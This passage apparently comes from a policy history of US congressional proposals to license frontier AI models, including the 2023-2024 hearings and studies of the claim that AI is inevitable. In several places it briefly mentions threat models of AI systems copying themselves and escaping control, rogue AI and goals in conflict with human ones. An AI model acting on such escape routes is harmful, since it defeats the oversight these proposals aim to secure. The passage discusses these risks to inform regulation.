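| Right to sue; no Section 230 protection | Hawley's principles and the senators' June bill | The senators' own position |
| Export limits | Amodei's supply-chain controls; Hawley's principles | Resemblance to Amodei; Hawley's version came first |
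| Notice that a user is dealing with AI | Montgomery and Russell | Resemblance |

Testimony seems to have influenced the licensing clause more than any other, because Hawley had been sceptical of agencies when the May hearing ended. He still had reservations in late June, when he told the Star that lawsuits were generally more effective than agencies, which "get immediately captured by the industry".

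The framework leaves out many of the witnesses' more specific requests. It has no test for whether a model can copy itself and escape, no staged release or product recall, no security standard for models stored on company servers, no kill switch, and no money for safety research. Most of these measures were meant to address loss of control, theft or biological weapons. The framework does call for "safety brakes", but its only examples are human review and notice of automated decisions. It names GPT-4 as a model that should need a licence, but does not mention that the July witnesses had justified licensing mainly by the danger of engineered pathogens and uncontrollable systems.

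The framework mentions employment only as something for the oversight body to monitor, although Blumenthal said at the next hearing that it "very much focuses on treatment of workers".

### The hearing of 12 September

At the subcommittee's third hearing, three witnesses gave their views on the framework to seven senators, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, supported it most strongly. In his written testimony, in Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023), he called it "a strong and positive step". At the hearing, he said a licence was indispensable for frontier models and the riskiest applications, and compared it to a driving licence.

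Ossoff asked Smith who would need a licence: the company that trains a model, the one that sells it, or the one that builds it into a product. Smith said the developer should get it, and that it should mostly be a licence to deploy. The maker of a future "GPT-12" would need certification before release, just as Boeing has to satisfy the FAA before United Airlines can fly a new plane. Training would need no permit, though a developer might have to tell an independent authority when a run began and ended.

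This system is lighter than the training licence in *Certified Safe*, and on its own it would do little to stop someone from stealing a model before release. Smith also wanted to license the companies that run the data centres, according to the law firm Akin's *Senate Judiciary Committee Holds Hearing on Oversight of AI* (2023). That would have partly addressed the risk of theft, but the framework did not adopt it. Microsoft is one of the largest of those companies, so Smith was asking for regulation of his own business, in a market that few newcomers can afford to enter.

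William Dally, chief scientist of the chip maker Nvidia, accepted "enhanced licensing and certification requirements" for AI services in high-risk sectors when necessary, but he resisted the framework's main idea of requiring permits to build models. He said the law should depend on how a model is used, because a model that chooses a medical procedure can kill someone, while one that controls a building's temperature can at worst waste power. He also thought that the spread of AI could not be contained, and called uncontrollable general intelligence "science fiction".

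Dally reasoned that a program can do no harm unless someone connects its output to something harmful, and that a company can always put a person in between. Blumenthal answered that science fiction "has a way of coming true". Dally is right about companies that keep a person there, but a law limited to high-risk sectors would not require companies in other sectors to do so. Such a law also faces the objection Hirono raised in May, that general-purpose systems are hard to sort by use.

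Dally also objected to strict export limits. He said that customers who could not buy American chips would buy others, and programmers would then write software for those chips, shifting leadership of the industry abroad. Nvidia had an interest in this argument, though it may still be correct. Smith replied that a company should turn down sales that would let customers abuse people's rights, even if a competitor then made those sales.

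Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, criticised the framework's approach for not going far enough. He warned Congress against "half measures", which he defined as steps that are necessary but not sufficient, and that create the illusion of having done enough while leaving the industry's financial incentives unchanged. His main examples were transparency, efforts to reduce bias and ethical principles. He made a similar criticism of audits and certifications, saying that companies turn them into box-ticking exercises.

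Hartzog wanted rules on how companies design AI systems, duties of loyalty and care towards the people whose data they hold, and bans on practices such as emotion recognition and predictive policing. He also urged lawmakers to "resist the idea that AI is inevitable", arguing that those who start with guardrails never ask whether a particular system should exist. The senators offered facial recognition as an example of something their framework would license, but Hartzog told Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that it was fundamentally dangerous and that he would prohibit it.

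Even so, Hartzog praised the framework for combining many legal tools, and Smith and Blumenthal both adopted his slogan against half measures. When Hirono asked what the phrase could mean for a technology that anyone can use for anything, Smith replied that everyone could agree half measures were not good enough, once they had defined them. Blumenthal closed the hearing by calling for "full measures, not half measures", although the framework contained none of the bans on Hartzog's list. The slogan did not settle much, since Microsoft and one of its sharper critics could both endorse it.

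### The closed forum of 13 September

The next day Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, held the first of his "AI Insight Forums", a series of listening sessions, closed to the public, at which senators heard from invited guests. He had said that the "traditional approach of committee hearings" was not enough for AI (Miller, 2023, *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*). The guests included Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the heads of Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and IBM, alongside labour and civil rights leaders. Schumer counted more than 60 senators at the morning session (Axios, 2023), many times the attendance at any of Blumenthal's hearings.

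Each guest had three minutes to speak. In the Associated Press article *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours*, Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) cite an unnamed person in the room who said that IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, opposed the licensing approach that other companies favoured. IBM had made this position public in a preview of his remarks, which Michigan Public (2023) quoted: "We should not create a licensing regime for AI". *Top U.S. tech leaders at Senate meeting agree AI regulation is needed* (Hemmadi, 2023) reports that Krishna said licensing would stifle innovation, while Altman still wanted it.

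Schumer told reporters that every guest raised a hand when he asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023, *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others*). The question was so broad that Krishna and Altman could give the same answer. The AP's source also described broad support for independent assessments of AI systems, which suggests that outside testing had a better chance of industry support than licensing did.

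Hawley refused to attend the closed forum, which he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech". He did not see why the Senate should invite "all the biggest monopolists in the world" to advise it and then shut out the public. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, was another prominent opponent of the closed session, according to Communications Daily (2023). Blumenthal welcomed the forum as a complement to his own work.

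Hawley had a practical point as well as a populist one. Smith had testified in public the day before, so anyone can read his answer to Ossoff about who needs a licence. Krishna's objection mattered at least as much to the framework's prospects, but it is known mainly from a press preview and an anonymous account, and no senator questioned him about it on the record.

### Objections and replies

Critics often argue that licensing protects the firms that already hold a licence. Smith conceded this danger, telling Ossoff that a licence should not be so hard to get that only a few big companies could manage it. Dally wanted AI tools to be available to everyone and "not concentrated in the hands of a few powerful firms". Hawley feared instead that the industry would come to control the agency.

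The conflict-of-interest rules responded to Hawley's version of the objection. The right to sue was a better response, since a captured agency could not stop a private citizen from going to court. Neither provision would make a licence cheaper. On cost, *Certified Safe* argues that few models would need approval, because in 2024 the most capable ones cost more than $100 million to train. A company that can afford that can probably afford the paperwork. This argument is convincing for general-purpose models, but not for small facial recognition vendors, which would also have needed licences under the framework.

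Open models, whose weights anyone can download, raise a harder problem. Krishna argued in his preview for supporting open innovation, and Dally worried about barriers for academics and entrepreneurs. The framework does not mention open models, although the two senators had written to Zuckerberg in June about the leak of Meta's model LLaMA. A developer that has published its weights cannot take them back or see what users do with them, so it would struggle to keep up the incident reporting that a licence required. Depending on how officials applied that condition, the framework might have ended open release for any model it covered.

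Exempting open models is also risky. Smith imagined a university researcher who builds an open model that does only four things well, one of which could help someone create the next pandemic virus. He proposed putting safety controls in the data centres where people run such models. Ossoff pointed out that someone could load a small model onto an offline device, and Hartzog feared that tracking every copy would require unprecedented surveillance. Smith's controls would therefore work less well for small models like the one in his example than for large models, which need a data centre.

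The framework's threshold was also vague. Ossoff told the witnesses that Congress would have to define "in words" what it was regulating, and asked whether the law should cover the most powerful models at any given time or every model above a fixed level. Covering only the most powerful models would release a dangerous model from oversight once enough better ones existed, while a fixed level would bring in more developers each year as the technology spread. Smith called this one of the critical questions but did not choose between the two. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security, responded that licensing would require Congress to define its key terms. Supporters could fairly reply that a one-page outline should not be expected to include definitions.

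Kang reported that IBM and Google had argued against creating a new oversight office. Smith favored using both the existing agencies and a new one. He wanted the FDA to keep handling drug approvals, so it would have to learn to assess AI, while a new body would handle frontier models.

It was unclear whether the new body would know enough to judge them. Blumenthal, who had warned in May about agencies without money or scientists, now said that the Federal Election Commission was often "a lot less than fully effective", and that an AI regulator would need resources and the will to act. But the framework did not cover budget, salaries or recruitment. Its strict conflict-of-interest rules might have made experts harder to recruit, because most people with experience of building frontier models work for the companies that the body would regulate. Congress could have eased this with high pay and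 long bans on returning to industry, but the senators had not worked out their proposal in that much detail.

### Why a framework is not a bill

During the September hearing, Hawley pressed Smith to raise the minimum age for Microsoft's chatbot from 13 and asked why parents should trust the company. Smith said he was not asking for trust, and that this was the reason to have a licensing obligation. Hawley replied that there "isn't a licensing obligation" at the time, and Smith explained that he meant the one in Hawley's framework.

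Unlike a bill, the framework had no number or legislative text, so a committee could not vote on it, other senators could not co-sponsor it, and critics could not offer amendments, such as an exemption for university researchers. The journalists Jalonick and O'Brien missed this difference when they wrote that Hawley had "introduced legislation" with Blumenthal to require licences. The two senators had only published an outline.

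At first, it helped that the framework was only a list of principles. It could include both the strong agency Blumenthal wanted and the lawsuits Hawley preferred, without deciding which would matter more. Smith could endorse it while describing a licence that applied mainly at release. Blumenthal said that he and Hawley had "no pride of authorship" and wanted criticism from anyone. But the loose form also let other senators avoid taking a position on licensing, since supporters could praise the outline without accepting a particular threshold and opponents never had to vote against it.

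Turning the framework into a bill would have forced the senators to answer Ossoff's questions, and not everyone on the subcommittee thought they could. Kennedy said that Congress was "not nearly ready" to write a bill that looked deliberately designed. He expected Congress to take small steps, and promoted his short bill with Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, to tell consumers when a machine had produced what they were seeing and who owned the machine.

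Blumenthal and Hawley also needed Schumer, because the majority leader largely controls which bills reach the Senate floor. Hawley had told Axios in June (*Scoop*, 2023) that any AI legislation would have to go through the Judiciary Committee and their subcommittee. Meanwhile, Schumer was running his own process with three other senators and planned to release his own legislation. Hawley called Schumer's interest encouraging but said "skepticism is merited given his track record" on social media issues.

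Blumenthal hoped to have a "detailed legislative proposal" ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy (2023), a law firm's blog. Neither senator introduced a licensing bill that year. Their next broad proposal for advanced AI, a 2025 bill, would make developers submit information to the Department of Energy and comply with its requirements before deploying a new model, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).

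## The argument that AI development cannot be stopped

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework did not propose halting work on powerful models, and Blumenthal had told the July hearing that he did not expect a pause in AI development. Remarks like this worry some critics of the industry, because a legislator who believes that nothing can stop a technology may see little point in trying to steer it. The companies building it then get their way without having to argue for it. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, finds this pattern in the Senate hearings. If she is right, the pattern weakens licensing more than lighter measures, because a licence means little unless the state is prepared to refuse it.

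### Leach's study of the hearings

Rachel Leach analysed the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that the subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, in which 21 witnesses gave 15 hours of testimony. The last three hearings covered journalism, election deepfakes and the perspectives of AI insiders. Leach classified the witnesses by affiliation, then marked passages of one to six lines in the testimony and grouped them into themes. As she worked, she wrote memos on the shared understandings of AI that the passages revealed.

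Leach drew on two theorists to decide what to look for. Steven Lukes held that powerful people can get their way by influencing what others believe their own interests to be. Langdon Winner described a lawsuit over a mechanical tomato harvester, which was developed at the University of California and eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Many people assumed machines are neutral, so they dismissed the farm workers' side as enemies of progress. Winner also thought a society has the most choice about a technology at the very beginning, so Leach chose early hearings.

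She found that industry witnesses often put forward three beliefs that senators took up: AI will bring tremendous benefits, AI is inevitable, and American companies' work on AI serves the country's values and interests. Russell, an academic, also spoke of the benefits, putting the cash value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more without explaining the figure. She calls the third belief "AI nationalism" and argues that all three let senators overlook present harms, such as discrimination and energy use, and made stricter laws look like "everything from infeasible to anti-American".

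Leach's evidence for the belief that AI development is inevitable comes mainly from four people. Dally, the Nvidia scientist, said, "The AI genie is already out of the bottle", because algorithms are public and anyone can send software around the world at the press of a button. Booker said, "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle". Altman contrasted building a super-powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once with giving people time to come to grips with AI. Leach points out that he left out the option of not building it. Blumenthal dismissed a pause and compared the state of the industry to a gold rush.

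### Checking the quotations

Some of Leach's details are wrong. She writes that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, but her appendix lists 21 witnesses. It places eight in the technology industry, three partly in it, and two formerly in it. Whether the industry was "overwhelmingly" represented therefore depends on whether one counts people such as Bengio, a professor, and William Saunders, who had left OpenAI. She also assigns Dally's remark about preserving the American lead to the first hearing, but he testified at the third, as the date on his written statement, *Testimony of Bill Dally, Chief Scientist and Head of Research, NVIDIA* (2023), confirms. That mistake is harmless, and she places his genie remark correctly, since PYMNTS's *US Senators Admit Tech Oversight Failures, Pledge Stronger Approach With AI* reported it from the September hearing.

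Leach's use of Klobuchar is a more serious problem. Leach quotes the senator's wish for an "American way of putting things in place" to introduce the hands-off approach that Rijul Gupta, the chief executive of DeepMedia, recommended at the deepfakes hearing. In the July transcript from the Senate Judiciary Committee, however, Klobuchar was asking Congress to "put in guardrails" and not just defer to the rest of the world, so she wanted American rules but not necessarily few of them.

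In context, Blumenthal's gold rush comparison was also a complaint about the absence of law. After agreeing with Hawley that AI work should employ Americans, he said he did not expect a pause, and then compared the industry to the Wild West, where "there are no rules" and few law enforcers were around to prevent crimes. He returned to the image near the end of the hearing, while warning that companies under economic pressure can cut corners. He also called for "a cop on the AI beat". The government could police AI companies even if it could not stop them from developing AI.

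Leach also says little about disagreement. She lists Hartzog among the witnesses but does not quote his warning against treating AI as inevitable, which he gave at the same hearing as Dally's genie remark. An interpretive study can reasonably select representative passages, but Leach does not report how often each theme appeared or how often someone contradicted it, so readers cannot tell how widely the witnesses and senators shared these understandings.

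### A pause dismissed, a licence proposed

Leach concludes that a belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to think that no legislation would "slow, or meaningfully shape" the development of AI. But Blumenthal evidently thought Congress could shape that development even though it could not stop it. According to the July transcript, he called AI "an inexorable flow of development" in his opening statement and added, "We can condemn it, we can regret it, but it is real." Later in the same statement, he listed a licensing regime among the rules he wanted to discuss, and he then wrote one with Hawley.

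The other senators do not fit her explanation well either. Booker used the genie image, but Pillsbury listed him among supporters of a federal AI agency. Dally used the same image and resisted permits for building models. Hawley thought AI's outcome was partly up to Congress, nearly the opposite of calling it inevitable, yet he backed the same framework as Blumenthal. In this small sample of four people, belief in inevitability was a poor predictor of who wanted licences.

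Leach could reply that the framework is weak evidence of a will to restrain anyone. It did not say when the oversight body could refuse a licence, and it never became a bill. Licensing also assumes that companies will build the models and only sets the terms. These are fair points, but the framework also had more ordinary problems. Its threshold was undefined and a Senate leader had his own plans, so it is hard to know how much of its failure to attribute to the inevitability of AI development.

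A narrower version of her claim is more convincing. Fortune (2023) reported that the signatories of the pause letter wanted six months for society to consider the risks. Bengio and Russell had both signed it, as Leach notes, and they were sitting in front of Blumenthal when he said a pause would not happen. He immediately asked who America's competitors were, and they answered that question instead. In this exchange, the assumption that a pause was impossible does seem to have kept a remedy from being considered.

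Even this does not establish that the belief caused the dismissal. Blumenthal may have judged a pause politically hopeless for other reasons and cited inevitability because it was convenient. No witness in May had argued for a pause either. Leach has no comparison group to separate these explanations. A better test would take many legislators and compare the bills sponsored by those who had called AI unstoppable with the bills sponsored by those who had not, controlling for party and views on other technology laws.

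### State reports and national strategies

In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) studied a larger set of documents. They found AI committees established by governors or legislatures in 31 states and analysed the reports that 18 of those states had published. Three researchers drew up a list of codes from seven randomly chosen reports, and one of the team applied it to all 18. They also scored how fully each report discussed the benefits and risks of AI in nine areas, from zero for no mention to two for a substantial discussion.

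The reports gave more attention to benefits than to risks. On health, for instance, they scored 23 of a possible 36 points for benefits and 17 for risks. On agriculture, they mentioned no risks. Migineishvili and colleagues concluded that the reports consistently presented AI as "transformative and unavoidable" and largely ignored the possibility of slowing or refusing its adoption. They suspect the choice of participants contributed to this. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside contributors came from industry.

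The scores do not measure belief in inevitability, so that finding depends on the researchers' interpretation. Some of their quotations show only that officials considered AI important, such as Massachusetts's statement that the country was at "a real inflection point". The clearest quotation is New Jersey's statement that "the learning curve is too steep to allow delay", but that was about how quickly the state should adopt generative AI tools. A state can want to adopt these tools quickly and still support licensing the companies that train them.

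Several committees also recommended regulation. Texas proposed mandatory risk assessments for high-risk AI in both government and business, and Illinois wanted assessments throughout a system's life. In 2020, Vermont's committee advised against new state regulations. Migineishvili and colleagues object that risk assessments already assume a technology will be adopted, and they discuss requiring its promoters to justify it first. Licensing similarly requires developers to prove their case, but it is not among the committee recommendations they describe.

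Committees may have left licensing out of their reports because they rarely discussed the dangers used to justify it, rather than because they believed AI development could not be stopped. None of the 18 reports mentioned the risk of an AI system pursuing goals in conflict with human ones, compared with 48 percent of the research documents in the study. Only about a sixth of the reports mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. Witnesses in Washington had cited these dangers when arguing for licences.

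National AI strategies allow a rough comparison between countries. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) reports that Bareis and Katzenbach studied policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany and found that all four countries portrayed AI as inevitable and disruptive. Yet France and Germany are now subject to the European Union's AI Act, and China has binding rules for AI services, while the US Congress has enacted no licensing or testing law for frontier models. A belief shared by all four governments cannot explain why their laws differ, although it could have weakened all of those laws.

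### Three manifestos

In their own study, Oldenburg and Papyshev compared one manifesto from each of three camps that disagree about nearly everything else. They examined each text's vision of the future, social values, view of science, and beliefs about how much people can still choose. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), represents those who fear that AI could destroy humanity. The investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* represents "accelerationists", who want to develop AI as fast as possible. The third text is the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), whose scholars concentrate on present harms to marginalised people.

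Oldenburg and Papyshev find a deterministic story in the positions of MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR. MIRI expects a superintelligence with the wrong goals to wipe out humanity unless governments can halt its development through an international "off switch". Andreessen expects markets and technology to produce abundance unless regulators interfere. DAIR expects AI to entrench existing inequalities unless communities resist. They argue that each camp narrows the debate by presenting its own remedy as the only way to change the future.

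Each of these stories is conditional, however, so "deterministic" is a questionable word for them. MIRI asks for a halt because it thinks governments could achieve one. DAIR defends the refusal to build harmful systems, and Oldenburg and Papyshev say that DAIR does not imagine AI as inevitable. A confident forecast with a single remedy may well be dogmatic, but it differs from Dally's claim that the genie is out. Someone who agreed with MIRI would want stronger legislation than Blumenthal did.

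One text per camp is also little evidence for conclusions about whole movements. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they offer only a snapshot and do not know how such stories reach policymakers. They still see determinism in existing policy, such as President Biden's compute threshold, which is based on the assumption that more compute means more danger. But that assumption is about which models are risky and has no bearing on whether governments can stop anyone from building them.

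As an alternative, they recommend pilot programmes, continuous monitoring and better ways to compensate people after harm. These measures fit incident reporting and liability better than licensing. They answer the objection that some catastrophes would leave no second chance by noting that nuclear regulators learned from accidents such as Three Mile Island, but they leave open whether AI is similar enough for the comparison to hold. This question matters a great deal for licensing, because Amodei and Bengio wanted controls to prevent disasters too severe to let happen even once.

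### Three claims about inevitability

People who say that AI is inevitable may mean that someone will build it, that their own country cannot affect how it is built, or that it will come soon. The table shows how much each claim, if true, would weaken the case for each of four possible remedies.

| Claim | Pause | Licence | Registration | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone will build it | Weakens the case for a pause in one country, though it could still buy time | Little effect, since developers within reach must still comply | None | Little, though foreign developers are harder to sue |
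| This country cannot affect how | Defeats a national pause | Defeats a training licence; a licence to sell or use the model survives | Leaves it useful only as information | Little, if the harm and the company's assets are local |
| It will come soon | Supports an early pause | Counts against waiting for a slow new agency | Favours it as quick to set up | Counts against relying on lawsuits, which take years |

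Even if someone will build a technology, it still matters who builds it, when, and how carefully. Bengio noted in July that severe penalties for counterfeiting money deter many people, and he wanted penalties at least as severe for "counterfeiting humans". Nobody expects the penalties for counterfeiting money to end it. Similarly, the United States cannot stop a foreign company from making a drug, but the company needs the FDA's approval to sell it to Americans.

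The claim that AI development cannot be stopped counts against a pause in a single country. Leach thinks the industry contradicts itself when it calls AI unstoppable and also so fragile that regulation would stall it. But both could be true, because development might be very hard to stop worldwide even though one country could easily lose its share. This connects the argument to the race with China. How much a country loses by pausing depends on its lead. If its companies are a year ahead of everyone else, a six-month pause halves that lead but also delays the world's most capable models by six months. A legislator has to weigh the lost lead against the delay, and calling AI development inevitable obscures that choice.

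Dally came closest to saying that a country cannot affect how AI develops. PYMNTS reported his view that no nation or company controls a chokepoint, because a model can fit on a USB drive and developers can train it in a data centre anywhere in the world. In July testimony, by contrast, Amodei had pointed to bottlenecks along the supply chain he wanted to secure. Bengio, another July witness, said that training a large model cost about $100 million and that very few companies could do it, so this was "a place where Government can act".

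Dally's examples were mostly of things that had already spread, such as published algorithms. Marcus had distinguished these from future systems in May, when he said that some genies were out but that there were "more genies yet to come from more bottles". Nobody has a new model on a USB drive until its developer has trained it and either released it or let someone steal it. If a released model cannot be recalled, that is a reason to require permission before release. The claim that AI development cannot be stopped is more accurate for a country with no frontier developers or chip makers, where a training licence would apply to almost nobody. Even that country could regulate sales and use, and PYMNTS quoted Dally as saying that governments can regulate "deployment and use".

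The belief that powerful AI will come soon mostly affects which remedy is practical. Amodei told Hawley that he would aim to have restraints in place by 2025 or 2026, and perhaps even 2024. He did not mind whether a new agency or an existing one ran the tests, as long as it happened quickly. A short timeline is a good objection to a licensing system that takes five years to set up. It is still a poor reason to do nothing, since a law passed too late for one model can cover the next. The timing was also uncertain. Bengio warned that "research is impossible to predict", and the longer end of his range, a couple of decades, would be ample time to build an agency.

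### Inevitability as a working assumption

A legislator can reject all three claims in their absolute form and still reasonably plan for AI development to continue, because the incentives to build AI are very large. Russell told the July hearing that start-ups pursuing human-level AI were receiving roughly $10 billion a month, about ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation, and that no government agency could match such sums. He called the technology's potential value "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward".

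Enforcement would also be difficult. Russell's example was the federal Do Not Call list, which is meant to prevent unwanted automated calls. He estimated that callers break that law hundreds of billions of times a year, mostly without consequences. A pause on frontier training would be easier to police domestically because few companies can afford it, but those companies have far more money at stake than a telemarketer. Foreign developers would also have to agree to the pause. Bengio feared that someone might build something dangerous with code from a university, which itself lacks the means to train large systems.

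Another reason is political. Members of Congress have limited time, and a senator who spends it on a pause that cannot pass may lose the chance to pass a licensing law that could. Blumenthal's remark has been accurate as a forecast, since Congress imposed no pause in the three years that followed. But he chaired the subcommittee and never proposed one, so he helped to make the forecast come true. The absence of a pause shows that legislators were unwilling to impose one, not that it was impossible. The companies' own pauses in 2026 showed that developers can stop work when they choose to.

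If AI development cannot be stopped, regulation has to account for models that no regulator has approved. Bengio estimated that the right regulation might make a rogue AI 100 times less likely, reducing a 10 percent chance to 0.1 percent. He did not show the senators his calculations, and he wanted countermeasures for the remaining risk. Russell suggested designing computers to run only programs they could verify as safe. Anyone evading this restriction would have to develop their own hardware, which he estimated would cost tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Both men still asked Congress to require licences, although they assumed that somebody would try to break the rules.

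## Congress turns to narrower proposals, October 2023 to December 2024

While Blumenthal and Hawley worked on their outline, President Biden used his existing powers to impose a lighter duty. He signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October. It required developers to tell the Commerce Department about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including how they protected its weights and what their safety tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ operations. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them, and cloud providers had to disclose the biggest training runs by foreign customers.

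This was closer to registration than to licensing, because the department could ask questions but could not stop a release. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents demand information from industry for national defence. Licensing would have required a new statute. Some Republicans thought he had already gone too far, and a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee (2024) held a hearing in March 2024 titled "White House Overreach on AI".

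In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, proposed a rule to make the reporting routine. *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) presented the rule as a way to assess "defense-relevant capabilities". Developers would report every quarter and include their plans for the next six months, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The plans mattered because no known model had yet crossed the threshold, so a rule limited to finished models might have collected no information. The bureau had not adopted the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

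### A licence for four dangers

On 16 April 2024, Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island and independent Angus King of Maine proposed a stronger framework. They attached the short document to their U.S. Senate letter (2024) to Schumer and the three senators working with him on AI. The framework was the first in Congress to deal "exclusively" with extreme risks, according to Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. Blumenthal and Hawley would also have licensed facial recognition, but the Romney group wanted to guard only against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons, and left bias, fraud, elections and jobs to other laws.

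The framework covered only models that were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and were either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear work. Companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing power would have to report big purchases and verify their customers' identities. A developer would have to notify the overseer before starting a training run, build in safeguards against the four dangers, and protect the model from theft. Before release, the developer would have to undergo an evaluation and obtain a licence. The evaluator could consider only whether the safeguards were sufficient.

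Licences would come in tiers. A low-risk model might qualify for open-source release, while a riskier one could be released only to vetted customers or for limited public use. The tiers provided for open models, which the Blumenthal–Hawley outline had not done.

The senators had not decided who would run it. They suggested the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, or a committee of existing agencies. They modeled the proposed committee on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American companies for threats to national security.

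### How the narrower danger changed the case

Narrowing the range of dangers covered made a licence easier to defend. Hirono had objected in 2023 that nobody could sort general-purpose systems by use. The Romney framework would not require this, because the regulator would ask whether each covered model could give someone real help with a weapon. The case for official review was also stronger than any offered for hiring software, because the government knows things about these weapons that companies do not. Much of nuclear weapon design is secret, so a developer cannot fully check its own model for that information.

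However, the evidence still mostly concerned future risks. The senators quoted Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, who had testified that a small group with powerful enough tools "could develop a novel chemical, biological, or cyber threat". They conceded that a dedicated person could already find much of the information online, but argued that the danger lay in putting it all in one tool that non-experts could use. They also cited a preliminary RAND study of chatbots and biological attacks. RAND's final results, published that January, had shown no significant difference between the plans of teams that had a chatbot and teams that had only the internet. The study tested 2023 models, so it does not refute a forecast about later ones, but the senators should have mentioned the final results.

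The framework also left out loss of control, the danger that had worried Bengio most. MIRI's *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) praised the senators but urged them to cover systems that their developers cannot control, since these could cause a catastrophe even in the hands of well-meaning people. If an evaluator ran the test Altman had proposed and found that a model could copy itself onto outside computers, that finding would be grounds to refuse a licence under the Romney framework only if officials counted it as a cyber threat.

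### The Senate roadmap

Schumer's working group published its roadmap for AI policy a month after receiving the letter. The roadmap called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI outside defence and left most of the legislating to committees. It encouraged those committees to work out when it would be justified to require evaluation of the most capable models before deployment. It did not recommend a licence or an agency to issue one.

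Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) reported that the roadmap "largely sidestepped" the threat to human survival. Romney told Roll Call that the country had taken no regulatory action to restrict conduct with "existential" consequences, and that he and others would like some. Romney's group had asked how the government should test and license models, while the working group was still asking when tests might be necessary.

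Milder bills did advance, including the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*, whose first title covered voluntary standards and evaluation tools. According to LegiScan, the Senate Commerce Committee voted on 31 July 2024 to send an amended version to the full Senate.

### The insiders' hearing

On 17 September 2024, Blumenthal's subcommittee questioned four former AI company insiders. Helen Toner had served on OpenAI's board until November 2023, and William Saunders had resigned from the company's safety research staff in February 2024. Margaret Mitchell had been a researcher at Google, and David Evan Harris had worked on responsible AI at Meta.

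The witnesses agreed most about incentives. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, Toner (2024) said that in some companies the launch date determines how much safety work gets done, when a clear safety standard should determine the date. Her main example, recorded in the transcript published by Hendrix (2024), was that Microsoft gave GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without waiting for approval from the joint board it had set up with OpenAI to approve releases. Saunders said OpenAI would promise customers a date and then decide how much safety work to do. Mitchell said people who work on safety struggle to get promoted because they cannot point to the bad headlines they prevented.

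All four witnesses had left the companies they described, and none of those companies had a witness there to respond. Toner still answered carefully when Hawley read her Altman's 2023 assurance that OpenAI tests extensively before every release and asked if it was accurate. She said one could accurately describe the company that way, and that the question was how much testing was enough and who decided. Her answer is a stronger argument for outside oversight than a charge of dishonesty would have been, because it applies to honest companies too.

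The witnesses disagreed about when AGI might arrive. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024) calls AGI plausible in "as little as three years", or by September 2027, and gives at least a 10 percent chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years. Toner said that some people in the companies expected AGI in one to three years, that many expected it in 10 or 20, and that she did not know when it would come. Mitchell doubted that "human-level intelligence" had a clear meaning. Harris told Blumenthal that the date might not matter, since the same policies would help with both deepfakes and superintelligence. That is reasonable for liability or labels on AI-generated material, but the date matters a great deal if Congress has to build a licensing agency first.

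Only Harris asked for licences outright at the hearing. Kennedy asked him, "What good is licensing going to do?" Harris answered that lawyers and doctors lose the right to practise if they violate their profession's code. When Kennedy asked what the code for AI should contain, Harris said systems should be designed so that they cannot harm people, discriminate or give harmful advice. No regulator could certify that a general-purpose model meets such a standard. Sixteen months after Altman's proposal, Harris still had no usable test to offer. The Romney group at least had a question that officials could try to answer.

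The other witnesses wanted lighter or more specific measures. Saunders asked for third-party testing before and after release, an independent oversight body, and legal protection for whistleblowers, including those who report dangers that are not illegal. He also said there were long periods when he or hundreds of other OpenAI engineers could have stolen GPT-4. Toner's six requests included mandatory disclosure and a statute making Biden's reporting requirement permanent. She also wanted a federal authority to license auditors, but developers could still release models without a permit. Mitchell emphasised documentation and research into how training data affects what a model does.

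Blumenthal feared that it was already becoming too late to regulate AI and, as in 2023, treated this as a reason to act quickly. The witnesses insisted that it was not too late, and Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, an attendee's account, identifies this as their main message. Blumenthal told them he hoped the text of his and Hawley's bill would be available "very, very shortly", but it was still not available at the end of the year.

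### From a licence to a veto

The House had meanwhile set up its own AI task force, with 12 members from each party. The task force made 89 recommendations in its report of 17 December 2024. Its members preferred small steps and wanted existing agencies to regulate AI in their own fields. They did not propose licences for frontier models.

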